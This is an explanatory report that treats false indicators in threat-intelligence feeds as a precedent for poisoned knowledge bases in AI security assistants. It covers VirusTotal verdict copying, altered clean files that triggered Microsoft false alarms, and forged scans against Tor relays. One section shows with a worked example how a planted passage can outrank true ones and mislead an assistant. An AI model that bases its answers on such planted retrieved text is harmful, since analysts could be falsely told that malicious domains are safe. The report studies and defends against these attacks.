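# False Indicators in Threat-Intelligence Feeds as a Precedent for Poisoned Knowledge Bases in LLM Security Tools

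## How shared indicators and retrieval-based assistants use outside information

Threat intelligence is information about cyberattacks, the tools used in them and the people who carry them out. Organisations share it so that defenders can recognise attacks others have already seen. Much of it circulates as indicators, which are machine-readable signs of malicious activity such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). A feed is a regularly updated list of indicators or reports that others subscribe to, and a sharing platform lets organisations exchange indicators, malware samples or written threat reports. The main users are security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems and respond to alerts.

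Threat-intelligence feeds contain false entries, some added by mistake and others planted to mislead. Security teams now also use assistants built on large language models, which answer questions from threat reports and other documents that outsiders may have written. An attacker who can get a false document into such an assistant's sources may be able to steer its answers. False indicators in feeds are a precedent for this attack, and how good a precedent they are depends on how each system takes in outside information.

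### From a sighting to a block

Suppose an employee opens an email attachment that installs malware, and the malware contacts the domain update-portal.example for instructions. An analyst finds the domain in the company's log of domain lookups. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) describes the life of an indicator such as this domain: discovery, assessment, sharing, deployment, detection, reaction and, when it no longer applies, removal.

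Assessment means deciding how far to trust the indicator and what to do with it. The analyst needs context, such as which attacker the indicator relates to, its role in the attack and when it was last seen. A server that the attacker owns is a precise indicator, but a legitimate web server that the attacker has broken into is a poor one because blocking it also cuts off its normal users.

The analyst then shares the domain through MISP, originally the Malware Information Sharing Platform, which is open-source software that organisations run on their own servers and connect to one another. The MISP project describes members as consumers, contributors or both. According to *Using the system*, a user guide from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, the analyst creates an "event" for the incident and adds the domain as an "attribute". The analyst ticks a checkbox on the attribute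 to let detection systems use it; otherwise, the domain serves only as background. Another setting keeps the event inside the organisation, lets it reach servers up to two connections away, or lets it pass freely between MISP communities. When the analyst publishes the event, the server alerts eligible users and sends the event to connected servers within those limits.

Organisations that do not run MISP can receive the same domain in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format for threat intelligence. STIX has a companion protocol, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), for moving the data between computers. Both began as specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security, and OASIS (2021), an industry standards body, published the current versions as standards. In STIX the core of the indicator is a pattern to look for:

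[domain-name:value = 'update-portal.example']

The later edition with draft corrections from OASIS (2025) requires every indicator to have a pattern and a date from which it is valid. The creator's identity, the creator's confidence and an expiry date are optional, so a recipient can get a valid indicator with none of them.

TAXII carries such objects over an encrypted web connection. Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), a client can read objects from a "collection" on a server and submit new ones at the same web address. The standard leaves each sharing community, vendor or product to set its own access rules.

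VirusTotal is a more open platform. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can submit a file or web address to the public website for checking by more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. The result is given as a count. In a sample report from VirusTotal, 44 of 60 security vendors marked a file as harmful. Registered users can add comments and vote on whether the item is dangerous. The vendors also see the results and use them to improve their own products, so those 44 judgements may not all be independent.

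Another company's firewall can then pick up the domain from a text file on a web server that lists one domain per line, a method described in Palo Alto Networks' *Policy Object*. The firewall fetches the file every five minutes by default. An administrator can set it to "sinkhole" the listed domains, which means it answers lookups with a substitute address so that the malware never reaches its server. Once an administrator has set up the list, the firewall imports and enforces changes to it without a configuration change, according to Palo Alto Networks' *External Dynamic List*, so nobody at the receiving company needs to approve each new entry.

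Other systems raise an alert and leave the decision to a person. Microsoft Sentinel, which collects an organisation's logs and searches them for signs of attack, has a built-in rule that compares those logs with Microsoft's own indicators. Microsoft's *Use matching analytics to detect threats* states that a match in a firewall log produces a high-severity alert if the firewall allowed the traffic and a lower-severity alert if the firewall blocked it. Sentinel then groups all alerts about one domain within 24 hours into a single incident. Customers can also import outside indicators, and Microsoft lists a TAXII connector as one way to do so.

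In January 2023, the open sharing community AlienVault held almost 65 million domain names, according to Paine and colleagues. They consider automatic intake critical for managing that many indicators, but advise defenders to weigh their confidence in each feed before letting its entries take effect without review. As an example of automation, they cite a filtering service from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The service can start filtering a newly listed domain across more than 925 public bodies immediately, but a wrong entry would spread just as fast.

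### The matching rule and its two errors

Indicator matching compares observed events with listed indicators, by exact value or a fixed rule. In the simplest case it is a test of set membership. Let x be a domain that a computer tries to contact, L the list of malicious domains and A an allowlist, a list of known harmless items that the system must not flag or block. Then

flag(x) = 1 if x ∈ L and x ∉ A; otherwise flag(x) = 0.

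For example, let the shared list be L = {update-portal.example, cdn-files.example} and the allowlist be A = {payroll.example}. A lookup of update-portal.example returns 1, so the firewall blocks it. Lookups of news.example and mail.update-portal.example return 0, the latter because it is a different string from update-portal.example. Palo Alto Networks' firewalls have an option to cover subdomains, but it is off by default. If somebody then adds payroll.example and supplier.example to L, the allowlist protects payroll.example, but every subscriber without its own exception for supplier.example starts blocking it.

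Blocking supplier.example is a false alarm, which marks something harmless as malicious. The opposite error, a false clearance, marks something malicious as harmless. Comparing an item with the list seldom causes either error. For file hashes, Paine and colleagues put the false-positive rate at effectively zero if the hash function is sound. That rate covers only whether the file is the one on the list, so a perfect match with an entry that should never have been listed is still a false alarm.

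An outsider who can only add entries to L can cause false alarms but no false clearances. A malicious domain missing from L gets through, but nobody has declared it harmless. To get a false clearance, the attacker needs a channel that marks things as harmless, such as an allowlist, a favourable vote on VirusTotal or a scanner that wrongly passes a file.

Outsiders can influence the data at several points before the comparison happens. An attacker who writes malware chooses which domains it contacts and which traces an analyst will find. Anyone can submit an item to VirusTotal. Members of a MISP community can publish events, and a TAXII client with the right permission can add to a collection. Anyone who can change the text file that a firewall fetches can change the blocklist directly. Palo Alto Networks allows unencrypted sources for these files, and its option to authenticate an encrypted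 source's web server with a certificate profile is off by default. The allowlist is usually harder for outsiders to change, because the organisation's own administrators maintain it.

Written reports can also enter this pipeline. MISP's *Open source threat intelligence* lists a tool that extracts structured data from free text and from reports on other websites. A false statement in a report can therefore become an indicator if the person importing the report accepts the extracted data.

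### From a question to an answer

A second analyst now sees update-portal.example in an alert and asks an assistant, "Which attack does this domain belong to, and is it safe to allow?" The model may have finished training before the domain existed. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with this by fetching passages from a document store, called the knowledge base, when the analyst asks the question. The model then answers from those passages.

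Borah, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a research system that shows the usual steps. Software first splits the documents into passages, here of up to 512 characters with an overlap of 20. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that stands for the text's meaning. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way:

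cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d a passage's. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The system keeps the top-k, the k passages with the highest scores:

R(q) = the k passages d in the knowledge base with the largest cos(q, d).

Borah and colleagues set k, the number of passages retrieved, to 3. The system places these passages in the prompt with the question, and the model answers from the combined text.

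Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question's embedding be q = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let k = 2.

| Passage | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report on the domain | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Advisory on the same malware | (0, 5) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Company password policy | (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The model receives the incident report and the advisory. An outsider then adds a passage with the vector (5, 12) that calls the domain a harmless update service. This passage scores 63/65, or about 0.97, so it ranks first, the incident report ranks second, and the advisory is no longer retrieved. The score measures how close a passage is to the question, not whether it is true. The attack succeeds only if the false passage is retrieved and the model then bases its answer on it.

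If the model's answer follows a false passage that describes a malicious domain as safe, the analyst receives a false clearance. A passage that describes a harmless supplier as malicious could cause a false alarm in the same way. An extra document can therefore cause either error, while an extra line in a blocklist can cause only a false alarm.

Borah and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 466 true-or-false statements about software vulnerabilities. Without retrieval, it scored 59.2% by answering "false" every time. With context that people had prepared in advance, it scored 82.8%. With plain top-k retrieval, it scored 57.6%, slightly worse than with no retrieval, and the researchers suspect that noisy or misleading passages were the cause. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are a poor guide to today's assistants, but the spread shows how much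 a model's answers can depend on the passages it is given, even when nobody is attacking.

Borah and colleagues improved matters by adding keyword search, which rewards passages that contain the question's exact terms. Their combined score is

score(d) = α · keyword(d) + (1 − α) · cos(q, d),

where keyword(d) is the keyword score, rescaled to a comparable range, and α sets the balance between the two. This raised accuracy to 62.5%. An extra point for any document containing the vulnerability number in the question raised it to 72.7%. Exact identifiers matter a great deal in security work, so the change makes sense, though an attacker can type a vulnerability number into a document as easily as anyone else.

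*LLM-powered threat intelligence* (Alhuzali, 2025) describes RAGIntel, another research system, which answers questions about attack techniques and the groups that use them. Its knowledge base is built from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that describes 163 groups and 826 pieces of software. RAGIntel combines embeddings with keyword search, retrieves ten passages and cuts them to three before the model answers. On 339 questions, it performed about as well as language models without retrieval. *Retrieval Augmented Generation for Robust Cyber Defense* (Rahman, Piryani and colleagues, 2024) describes CyRAG and GraphCyRAG, which also draw on public catalogues of vulnerabilities, software weaknesses and attack methods.

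### Where outsiders can write to an assistant

These are all research systems, and their sources are more carefully controlled than an open feed. Alhuzali assumes that ATT&CK's records are accurate and complete, and argues that expert review of the catalogue reduces the risk of planted material but doesn't remove it. The risk grows as the knowledge base takes in more open sources. Borah and colleagues tested only official vulnerability and weakness records, but they count vendor advisories and MISP among the most relevant sources for security assistants. They also warn that malicious sources could spread false intelligence.

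Each attribute in MISP has a comment field, which CIRCL describes as purely informational. The server does not use the comment to link events, and a firewall that blocks by domain does not need it. But if an organisation loaded whole MISP events into a knowledge base, the system would embed and retrieve the comment like any other text, and could include it in the model's prompt.

An assistant that examines alerts, logs or suspicious files may also read text that an attacker wrote, even if every document in its knowledge base is sound. That text may include commands. Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction.

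Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or altering documents so that a RAG system gives answers the attacker wants. In training-data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so deleting the bad examples may not undo the effect, and repairing it may require further training. Knowledge-base poisoning does not change the weights. A false passage affects an answer only when the system retrieves it, and removing the passage and its copies from the store makes it unavailable for new questions. A false entry in a feed is similar, since it also does damage for as long as it stays on the list.

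## Altered files sent to VirusTotal

VirusTotal shows antivirus vendors one another's verdicts and forwards files to vendors whose scanners missed them. *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (Harley and Canto, 2011) reports that it sent the industry tens of thousands of possibly infected files a day in 2011. Harley worked with the antivirus company ESET, and Canto worked for Hispasec, which ran VirusTotal at the time. Forwarding gives vendors a second chance to catch malware, but a vendor that copies a rival's verdict without examining the file also copies the rival's mistakes. Several companies ran experiments around 2010 that showed vendors were doing this. In the years that followed, unknown people sent VirusTotal altered copies of clean programs, and products from Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab then flagged the clean originals.

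Product tests gave vendors a reason to copy each other's detections. *On the way to better testing*, a 2010 post on Kaspersky Lab's Securelist site, describes magazines that preferred cheap tests on as many as a million files. Testers could examine only some of these files and sorted the rest by their source and by how many scanners flagged them. A product could therefore lose marks for correctly passing a clean file that other products had wrongly flagged.

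### Experiments on copied verdicts

In an early experiment in 2009, a German computer magazine made a clean file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged the file.

Kaspersky Lab then repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Its staff made 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them and re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other companies, up to 14 of them, had flagged all ten files with fake detections. According to Securelist, aggressive heuristics (rules of thumb that flag unusual features) probably caused some of these detections. The post gives no results for the other ten files, which could have shown how many detections were due to heuristics.

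Later accounts of this experiment disagree about who made the files and how many there were. In August 2015 Reuters reported that Kaspersky Lab had created ten harmless files. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, cited the Reuters story but attributed the ten files to a German magazine. Kaspersky Lab (2015) put the number at 20. According to Securelist's 2010 post, Kaspersky Lab made 20 files and falsely flagged ten of them, while the magazine had made a single file for its own earlier test. This explains most of the disagreement, and KrebsOnSecurity seems to have merged the two experiments. The numbers still come from Kaspersky Lab itself, though the company gave all the files to journalists so that they could repeat the scans.

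The figure of 14 vendors also makes the copying look more uniform than it was. ESET, which had not flagged any of the files, pointed out in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors flagged only one or two of them. At least one company marked all the files, but only as "suspicious" and only in its online scanner. ESET also raised the more worrying possibility that the fake detections had spread to a file outside the experiment, because at least two products apparently went on to flag a trivial program that somebody had built with the same compiler and settings as the test files.

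A test file from Panda Security, a Spanish antivirus company, gives clearer evidence of copying, because a wrong name spread along with the verdict. In March 2010 Panda published a harmless program that let customers check their connection to its online scanning service, and it set its own servers to flag the program. Symantec's product marked the file as suspicious because few people had it. On 20 March Kaspersky Lab's product misidentified it as Bredolab, an unrelated malware family. Five other products used the Bredolab name by the end of the month, and 14 did by mid-May. Two of them kept the variant label "djl" from Kaspersky Lab's name. Several analysts might independently find a rare file suspicious, but they would be unlikely to choose the same wrong family. Kaspersky Lab removed its detection by early June. Other vendors copied its Bredolab label, which appears to have been an honest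 mistake, just as they copied the deliberately fake detections in Kaspersky Lab's own experiment.

Boris Sharov, the chief executive of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, described a third experiment to KrebsOnSecurity. Dr.Web slightly modified two clean files and sent them to a testing laboratory, explaining that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and about a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web never flagged the files, so the first verdicts must have come from other vendors' own errors. The later increase could have come from copying or from slower scanners independently making the same error. Sharov was also recalling the test more than three years later, and it reflected badly on his competitors.

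### Agreement among vendors that copy

These experiments matter for anyone who reads the count on a VirusTotal report as a measure of confidence. Suppose that a scanner flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of clean ones. One flag is then 0.90/0.01 = 90 times as likely for a malicious file as for a clean one. If three vendors examine the file separately and their errors are unrelated, the strength of the evidence multiplies:

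0.90³ / 0.01³ = 90³ = 729,000.

If the second and third vendors copy the first, all three flag the file whenever the first does, and the ratio stays at 90 however many more vendors copy it. Agreement is corroboration only if the sources reached their verdicts without copying one another, and a count of flags does not show whether they did. RAG defences that give more weight to a claim when several documents repeat it have the same problem.

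Later research found that the problem went well beyond a few test files. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, studied how VirusTotal verdicts change over time. According to *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022), Zhu's team re-scanned 14,000 malware samples every day for more than a year and looked for scanners that changed their verdicts at similar times. They found five groups of highly correlated scanners. They also modeled which scanners influenced which others and concluded that copying was widespread in the industry.

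Scanners can also reach the same verdict without copying one another, because companies license their engines to others and some sell several products of their own. *MalDICT* (2023) identified 11 products in its dataset that used the BitDefender engine to some degree. A flaw in a shared engine can make all the products that use it wrong about the same file, even if they are otherwise good scanners.

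*ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts into a single family name, counts matching labels from products known to be related as one vote. In the example above, this would bring the ratio for three copied flags back to 90. But the correction depends on knowing which products are related, and some correlations between products remain poorly understood.

### Altered copies of clean programs

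The experiments used files that nobody needed, so a false alarm about them did little damage, but the attacks that vendors reported between about 2009 and 2013 involved software that people had installed. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, AVG's former chief technology officer, told Reuters that his company had received waves of bad samples, usually four times a year, for about four years. The last wave arrived at the start of 2013. Employees at Avast, another antivirus company, found a large range of altered network drivers, with duplicates for different language versions.

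In November 2012, Kaspersky Lab's products mistakenly flagged the client programs of the gaming platform Steam and the Chinese messaging service QQ, along with the game centre of the Russian internet company Mail.ru. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, traced the errors to several dozen altered copies of these programs, which the company had received over the previous months through VirusTotal and similar channels. Somebody had added malicious code to each copy, apparently at the point where automated systems would look for it. Kaspersky Lab's systems judged the copies malicious and stored them in its database. The false alarms began when the developers released updates, because the new versions closely resembled the altered copies. Eugene Kaspersky does not explain why the older versions were not flagged. One likely reason is that the company already had them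 on file as clean.

Microsoft's case is the best documented, because two of its employees presented it at the Virus Bulletin security conference in October 2013. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that on 7 March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus software wrongly flagged three programs: an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a file utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. The day before the errors, its automated systems had received hundreds of clean files altered to contain fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other vendors used to recognise malware.

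The attack exploited the way vendors turn one sample into a rule for recognising others:

1. The attacker takes a clean program and adds a fragment that scanners associate with malware. The fragment does not have to do any harm.
2. The attacker uploads the altered copy to VirusTotal. Some scanners recognise the fragment and flag the file, and other vendors receive it.
3. A vendor's automated system weighs the fragment and the rivals' verdicts and classifies the whole file as malicious.
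4. The system writes a signature, a pattern for recognising the file and its relatives. Most of the altered copy is still the clean program, so the signature may draw on clean code.
5. The vendor sends the signature to its customers, whose antivirus software flags any file that contains this code, including the untouched original.

For instance, let the clean installer consist of the pieces C = {c₁, c₂, c₃} and the altered copy of A = {c₁, c₂, c₃, m}, where m is the added fragment. A signature S flags a file x if x contains every piece of S:

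flag(x) = 1 if S ⊆ x; otherwise flag(x) = 0.

If the system chooses S = {c₁, c₂}, it flags both the altered copy A and the original C. If it chooses S = {m}, or uses a hash of the complete altered copy, it flags A but not C. The attack therefore succeeds or fails at step 4. The attacker never submits C, the file that customers lose, whereas someone who adds a harmless domain to a blocklist submits that domain itself.

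According to Batchelder and Jia (2013) in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the slides for the Microsoft talk, the system misclassified the altered files as disguised malware and wrote a "proactive" signature, a broad kind intended to catch variants as well. The signature matched clean code, and a partner company that copied it then raised the same false alarm. Microsoft already kept large lists of clean files and tested signatures before release, but these checks did not catch the three errors.

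By 12 April the investigators had counted about 300 altered clean files. A second series, which tested a different weakness, began at the end of that month and reached about 2,000 junk files by October. Some of Microsoft's automated signatures relied on a checksum, a short number computed from part of a file, which two unrelated files can share. One junk file matched the signature of a clean game emulator, and this nearly caused another false alarm. Batchelder and Jia warned that an attacker could use such a match to trigger a false alarm for a chosen program. They searched three months of records for such an attack and found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive.

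The evidence that somebody planted the files in Microsoft's case is strong. The sender used Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and Microsoft never saw the files on customers' computers. Fragments of several vendors' detection patterns are also unlikely to end up in hundreds of clean programs by accident. The public evidence for AVG and Avast is what executives told a reporter. Kaspersky Lab published an account of its case but declined to give Reuters copies of the files.

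### The allegation against Kaspersky Lab

In August 2015 Reuters reported an allegation by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab that the company had itself carried out attacks of this kind. They described a secret campaign against Microsoft, AVG, Avast and other companies that had run on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. According to the two, Kaspersky researchers spent weeks or months at a time working out how rivals' scanners made decisions, then added bad code to common files and sent the altered files anonymously to VirusTotal. The sources also claimed that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software.

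Kaspersky Lab denied ever conducting such a campaign, and Eugene Kaspersky called the accusations "complete nonsense". The two former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail. Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, had told his staff not to try to identify the culprit, because he thought fixing systems that relied on trust mattered more.

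Two weeks later, Reuters reported on emails from 2009 in which Eugene Kaspersky appeared to discuss using false alarms against AVG. One also mentioned a success against a competitor in China in 2002–2003. An unnamed Chinese expert told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had faked some detections there, knowing that a rival, Jiangmin, would copy them. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment. If the emails are genuine, they show that Eugene Kaspersky was interested in the tactic before the attacks on AVG ended, but Reuters noted that they do not confirm that he attacked AVG. Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and repeated its denial.

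Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected that the files came from well-equipped malware writers who wanted some fun at the industry's expense. Vendors met privately in 2013 to compare what they knew. Eugene Kaspersky said some participants thought another antivirus company could be responsible, while others suspected a powerful attacker learning how to get malware past the main scanners. Sharov doubted that Kaspersky Lab would have attacked its rivals on purpose, although he confirmed that his company and Kaspersky Lab had both run experiments on copying. Nobody has publicly established who sent the files. The experiments do not settle the question, because Kaspersky Lab announced its own and used files that no customer needed.

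### What vendors changed

AVG set up filters for the bad samples and improved its detection engine, and Ben-Itzhak told Reuters that the waves then stopped. Kaspersky Lab changed its detection algorithms. Microsoft's changes are the most specific on record, and Batchelder and Jia explained which weakness each one addressed.

| Weakness | Microsoft's change |
|---|---|
| Signatures drew on the clean parts of altered files | Detect such files automatically and use only narrower, "static" signatures for them |
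| Unrelated files could match the same static signature | Require a match with a file's SHA-1 hash, a much longer fingerprint than the old checksum |
| Attackers might send false reports that appear to come from customers' computers | Monitor those reports for anomalies |
| Rivals' detections could make a harmless file seem important | Stop giving files credit for those detections, and require those who share samples to attest to their source |

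The first two changes protect clean software by narrowing what a signature can match, but a narrow signature also misses malware that an attacker has slightly modified. VirusTotal (2015) described the same tension, tracing many mistaken detections to the generic signatures and heuristics that vendors use to catch new threats. Vendors therefore cannot solve the problem by matching exact hashes alone.

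The last change concerns provenance, the record of who produced an item and how it reached the user. Microsoft had an example of its importance from August 2013, when two of the crafted files turned up in the test set of AV-Test, a German laboratory that compares antivirus products. Vendors had passed files to aggregators, which shared them with testers, who ultimately trusted the vendors as sources. A product that correctly ignored the two files would have appeared to miss malware in the kind of test that had encouraged vendors to copy verdicts.

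Sharov described another safeguard, the clean-file test, in which a vendor checks incoming samples against a collection of known good programs. He argued that a vendor that analyses every file itself cannot fall for altered copies, but admitted that no company can collect every clean file. Dr.Web still had false alarms for that reason. He added that some vendors had invested little in such checks and gained a large market share anyway.

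By 2015, security executives told Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem. They partly credited vendors that had stopped accepting competitors' verdicts without question and spent more on weeding out errors. No published measurement shows whether the improvement came from these changes or from attackers losing interest.

### Mutated ransomware samples

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records a later case that involved files derived from real malware, "VirusTotal Poisoning" (AML.CS0002). Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples of it to a sharing platform within a short time. The samples had the same compilation time and equivalent text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had used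 a code-rewriting tool to produce mutated versions of one real sample.

Most of the mutated files would not run, according to MITRE, but several vendors still classed them as the same ransomware family. The label correctly identified the files' origin but misleadingly implied that they worked. Customers lost no useful software, unlike those whose printer installer Microsoft had flagged. The more likely harm was to statistics, since a burst of broken copies can make a ransomware family look more active than it is.

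MITRE goes further and states that the samples poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the family. This would be training-data poisoning, not knowledge-base poisoning, and the entry contains no evidence that any model's performance changed. The entry dates the case only to 2020, cites no references, and omits the ransomware family, the vendors and the number of samples. The source and motive are unknown, so the files could have come from an attacker, a researcher or somebody trying out the tool.

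The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also lists the case, as *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023). That entry repeats MITRE's description word for word, labels it an ATLAS case study and adds no evidence, so the two listings are effectively a single source.

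## Forged scans against Tor relays and decoy domains in XLoader

Whoever misled Microsoft's antivirus software had to upload altered files to VirusTotal, but other attackers don't need to submit anything. Many indicators come from machines that automatically record activity, and an attacker can generate misleading activity for them to record. In October and November 2024, somebody sent forged traffic that appeared to come from Tor relays, the volunteer-run servers that carry Tor traffic, and some hosting companies suspended relays as a result. The malware FormBook and its successor XLoader hide the server that controls them by also contacting dozens of unrelated domains, so a recording of their traffic lists mostly harmless domains.

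A platform can trace a false record to its submitter and stop accepting that person's records, but this does not work against a forged observation, because the collector is honest and its log may be accurate. If a packet arrives with 203.0.113.7 as its source address, the log entry can describe the packet correctly even though a different machine may have sent it. Knowing which sensor made the entry, and when, does not reveal the real sender.

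### How an attacker forges a connection attempt

The sender of an internet packet fills in the source address, and routers need only the destination to deliver it. Pierre Bourdon, a relay operator who blogs as delroth, explains that a network can drop outgoing packets that carry somebody else's address. This practice, known as BCP 38, dates from 1998 and works only near the sender, because a large carrier legitimately passes on traffic from all over the internet. An attacker can therefore forge source addresses through any provider that does not filter.

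TCP, the protocol behind most login connections and much web traffic, opens a connection in three steps:

1. The client sends a SYN packet, which asks to connect.
2. The server sends a SYN-ACK reply to the source address on that packet. The reply contains a 32-bit number that the server has chosen.
3. The client sends an ACK packet that confirms the number.

If an attacker puts a relay's address on the SYN packet, the server's reply goes to the relay. The attacker never sees the number and has to guess it. When the server chooses it unpredictably, the chance that one guess is right is

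1/2³² ≈ 1 in 4.3 billion.

The relay also normally rejects the unexpected reply with a reset packet, which ends the attempt. An outsider can therefore easily forge the first packet but normally cannot complete the handshake unless they control the relay or can read the traffic on its way there.

### From a forged packet to a suspended relay

*Defending the Tor network*, by the Tor Project's community team lead, gus (2024), dates the first complaints to 20 October. The complaints alleged that Tor's directory authorities, the servers that maintain the list of relays, were scanning other networks for open ports. The attack focused on non-exit relays, which pass encrypted traffic within the Tor network and have no reason to scan outside machines.

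On 29 October, Bourdon received a complaint that his hosting company, Hetzner, had forwarded from a firm called WatchDogCyberDefense. The firm's log listed 25 blocked attempts to reach port 22 over about 73 minutes. Port 22 is the usual port for SSH, a remote login protocol, and a server that suddenly starts probing it on other machines is often infected with malware. Bourdon searched the server for an hour or two and found nothing wrong. He then noticed reset packets from port 22 of machines that his server had never contacted. They were replies to connection attempts in which somebody else had forged his server's address as the source. His relays with other providers, in other countries, were receiving them too.

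He reconstructed the probable chain of events. The attacker sends SYN packets with a relay's address as the source to many machines, perhaps choosing honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) and networks known to complain automatically. A sensor logs the relay as a scanner, and software turns the log into a complaint to the relay's hosting company. The address may also go onto a blocklist, whose subscribers then refuse all traffic from the relay, whatever the port. After enough complaints, the hosting company may suspend the server. The attack works even if everyone except the attacker acts honestly, as long as nobody checks whether the relay sent the packets.

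In *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22?*, Bourdon asked other operators on a Tor mailing list what they were seeing. Jonathan Proulx of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied that one complaint about "port scanning" cited only three SYN packets. Another operator had 11 addresses at Hetzner, and only the three that hosted relays drew complaints, which suggests that the attacker was targeting relays. The clearest evidence of spoofing came from an operator who had firewalled off the complaining network on 30 October but later received a complaint that the relay had sent traffic there on 3 November.

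Checking an address against a second service can also create false confidence. *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"*, a post to a mailing list for network operators, quotes WatchDogCyberDefense as explaining that it looked up source addresses on VirusTotal and found them "infected with malware". Such a lookup helps only if VirusTotal's information does not come from the same forged packets. Otherwise, it repeats the original mistake and makes it more credible because VirusTotal is better known.

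The Tor Project inferred from the pattern that the attacker wanted relays on blocklists. The operators documented complaints and suspensions in detail but did not name a shared blocklist that listed the relays. The case is therefore strong evidence that forged traffic can get a server suspended, but weaker evidence that it reached threat feeds.

### The damage and the search for the sender

The Tor Project said the attack took "a few relays offline temporarily" and had no effect on Tor users. It did not give an exact number of relays. Some providers had also blocked the addresses of directory authorities, which could make a relay drop off Tor's list.

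The harm to individual operators depended heavily on how much their hosting company trusted an automated complaint. Marie, who ran relays at IONOS, lost ten servers at once, and only two were back by 8 November. She thought other factors might have contributed, since she had about 13 of the company's one-euro-a-month servers, which could have looked like abuse in itself. Another operator's provider shut down a relay without sending a message. Hetzner's legal team, however, told Bourdon that the company did not usually act on this kind of report, and an operator at OVH answered four complaints without losing service.

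A forged source address gives the victim no way to trace the sender. Bourdon thought tracing the packets would take help from a provider further up their path. Andrew Morris, the founder of GreyNoise, a company that records scanning across the internet, wrote in a message reposted in *Someone is attacking Tor right now* that he was working with partners to "triangulate the true origin" and have it disconnected. On 7 November, 18 days after the first complaints, gus (2024) announced in *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* that the origin had been found and shut down. The announcement credited Morris and anonymous contributors, but did not identify the attacker or explain the tracing method. Readers asked for both in the comments under the post but got no answer there. SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* also described the attacker as unknown.

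Complaints continued after the shutdown, as Roger Dingledine of the Tor Project had predicted, because hosting companies were still working through old ones. But this backlog does not explain everything operators reported. One operator saw forged packets with relay addresses until 11:49 UTC on 9 November, and later received a complaint about a connection attempt on 11 November. Dingledine suggested that the attacker might have moved to a new host, that a copycat might have started, or that the operator had misread ordinary packets. The operator rejected the last explanation.

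Another operator counted unexpected replies from port 22, including 66 at a relay that had started after the announcement, but found none on machines that had never run a relay. The operator took this as proof that the forgery was continuing, and later suspected that the attacker was using connections to a current relay operator to trigger the forged packets. About ten relays used port 22 themselves, as Dingledine noted, so some of the packets could have been ordinary Tor traffic. The shutdown clearly reduced the attack, but the public evidence does not show whether the attack ended that day.

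### Evidence that is costly to forge

Suppose a blocklist adds an address once k separate sensors have reported it. An attacker can make them all report the wrong address by sending each one a packet with the same false source address. This works even if the sensors are completely independent, unlike the antivirus vendors on VirusTotal, which often agreed because they copied one another. Raising k from 3 to 100 would require the attacker to send only 97 more packets.

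A better rule counts only evidence that is hard to forge, such as completed handshakes. If a rule lists an address after 100 SYN packets, an attacker can get it listed by forging 100 packets. If the rule requires a completed handshake instead, the attacker must control a machine at that address, read traffic on its way there, or make a one-in-4.3-billion guess.

DShield's *Increase in Number of Sources January 3rd and 4th* describes a jump in the number of addresses scanning the networks of volunteers who send DShield their firewall logs. Many of the addresses began with 103, and their scans targeted ports 22 and 23, both used for remote login. If the scans were real attempts to log in, DShield's honeypots should have recorded more login attempts, which require a completed connection. Instead, the number of addresses in that range making login attempts fell from 562 on 2 January to 526 on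 3 January and 284 on 4 January. DShield concluded that the scanning addresses were forged.

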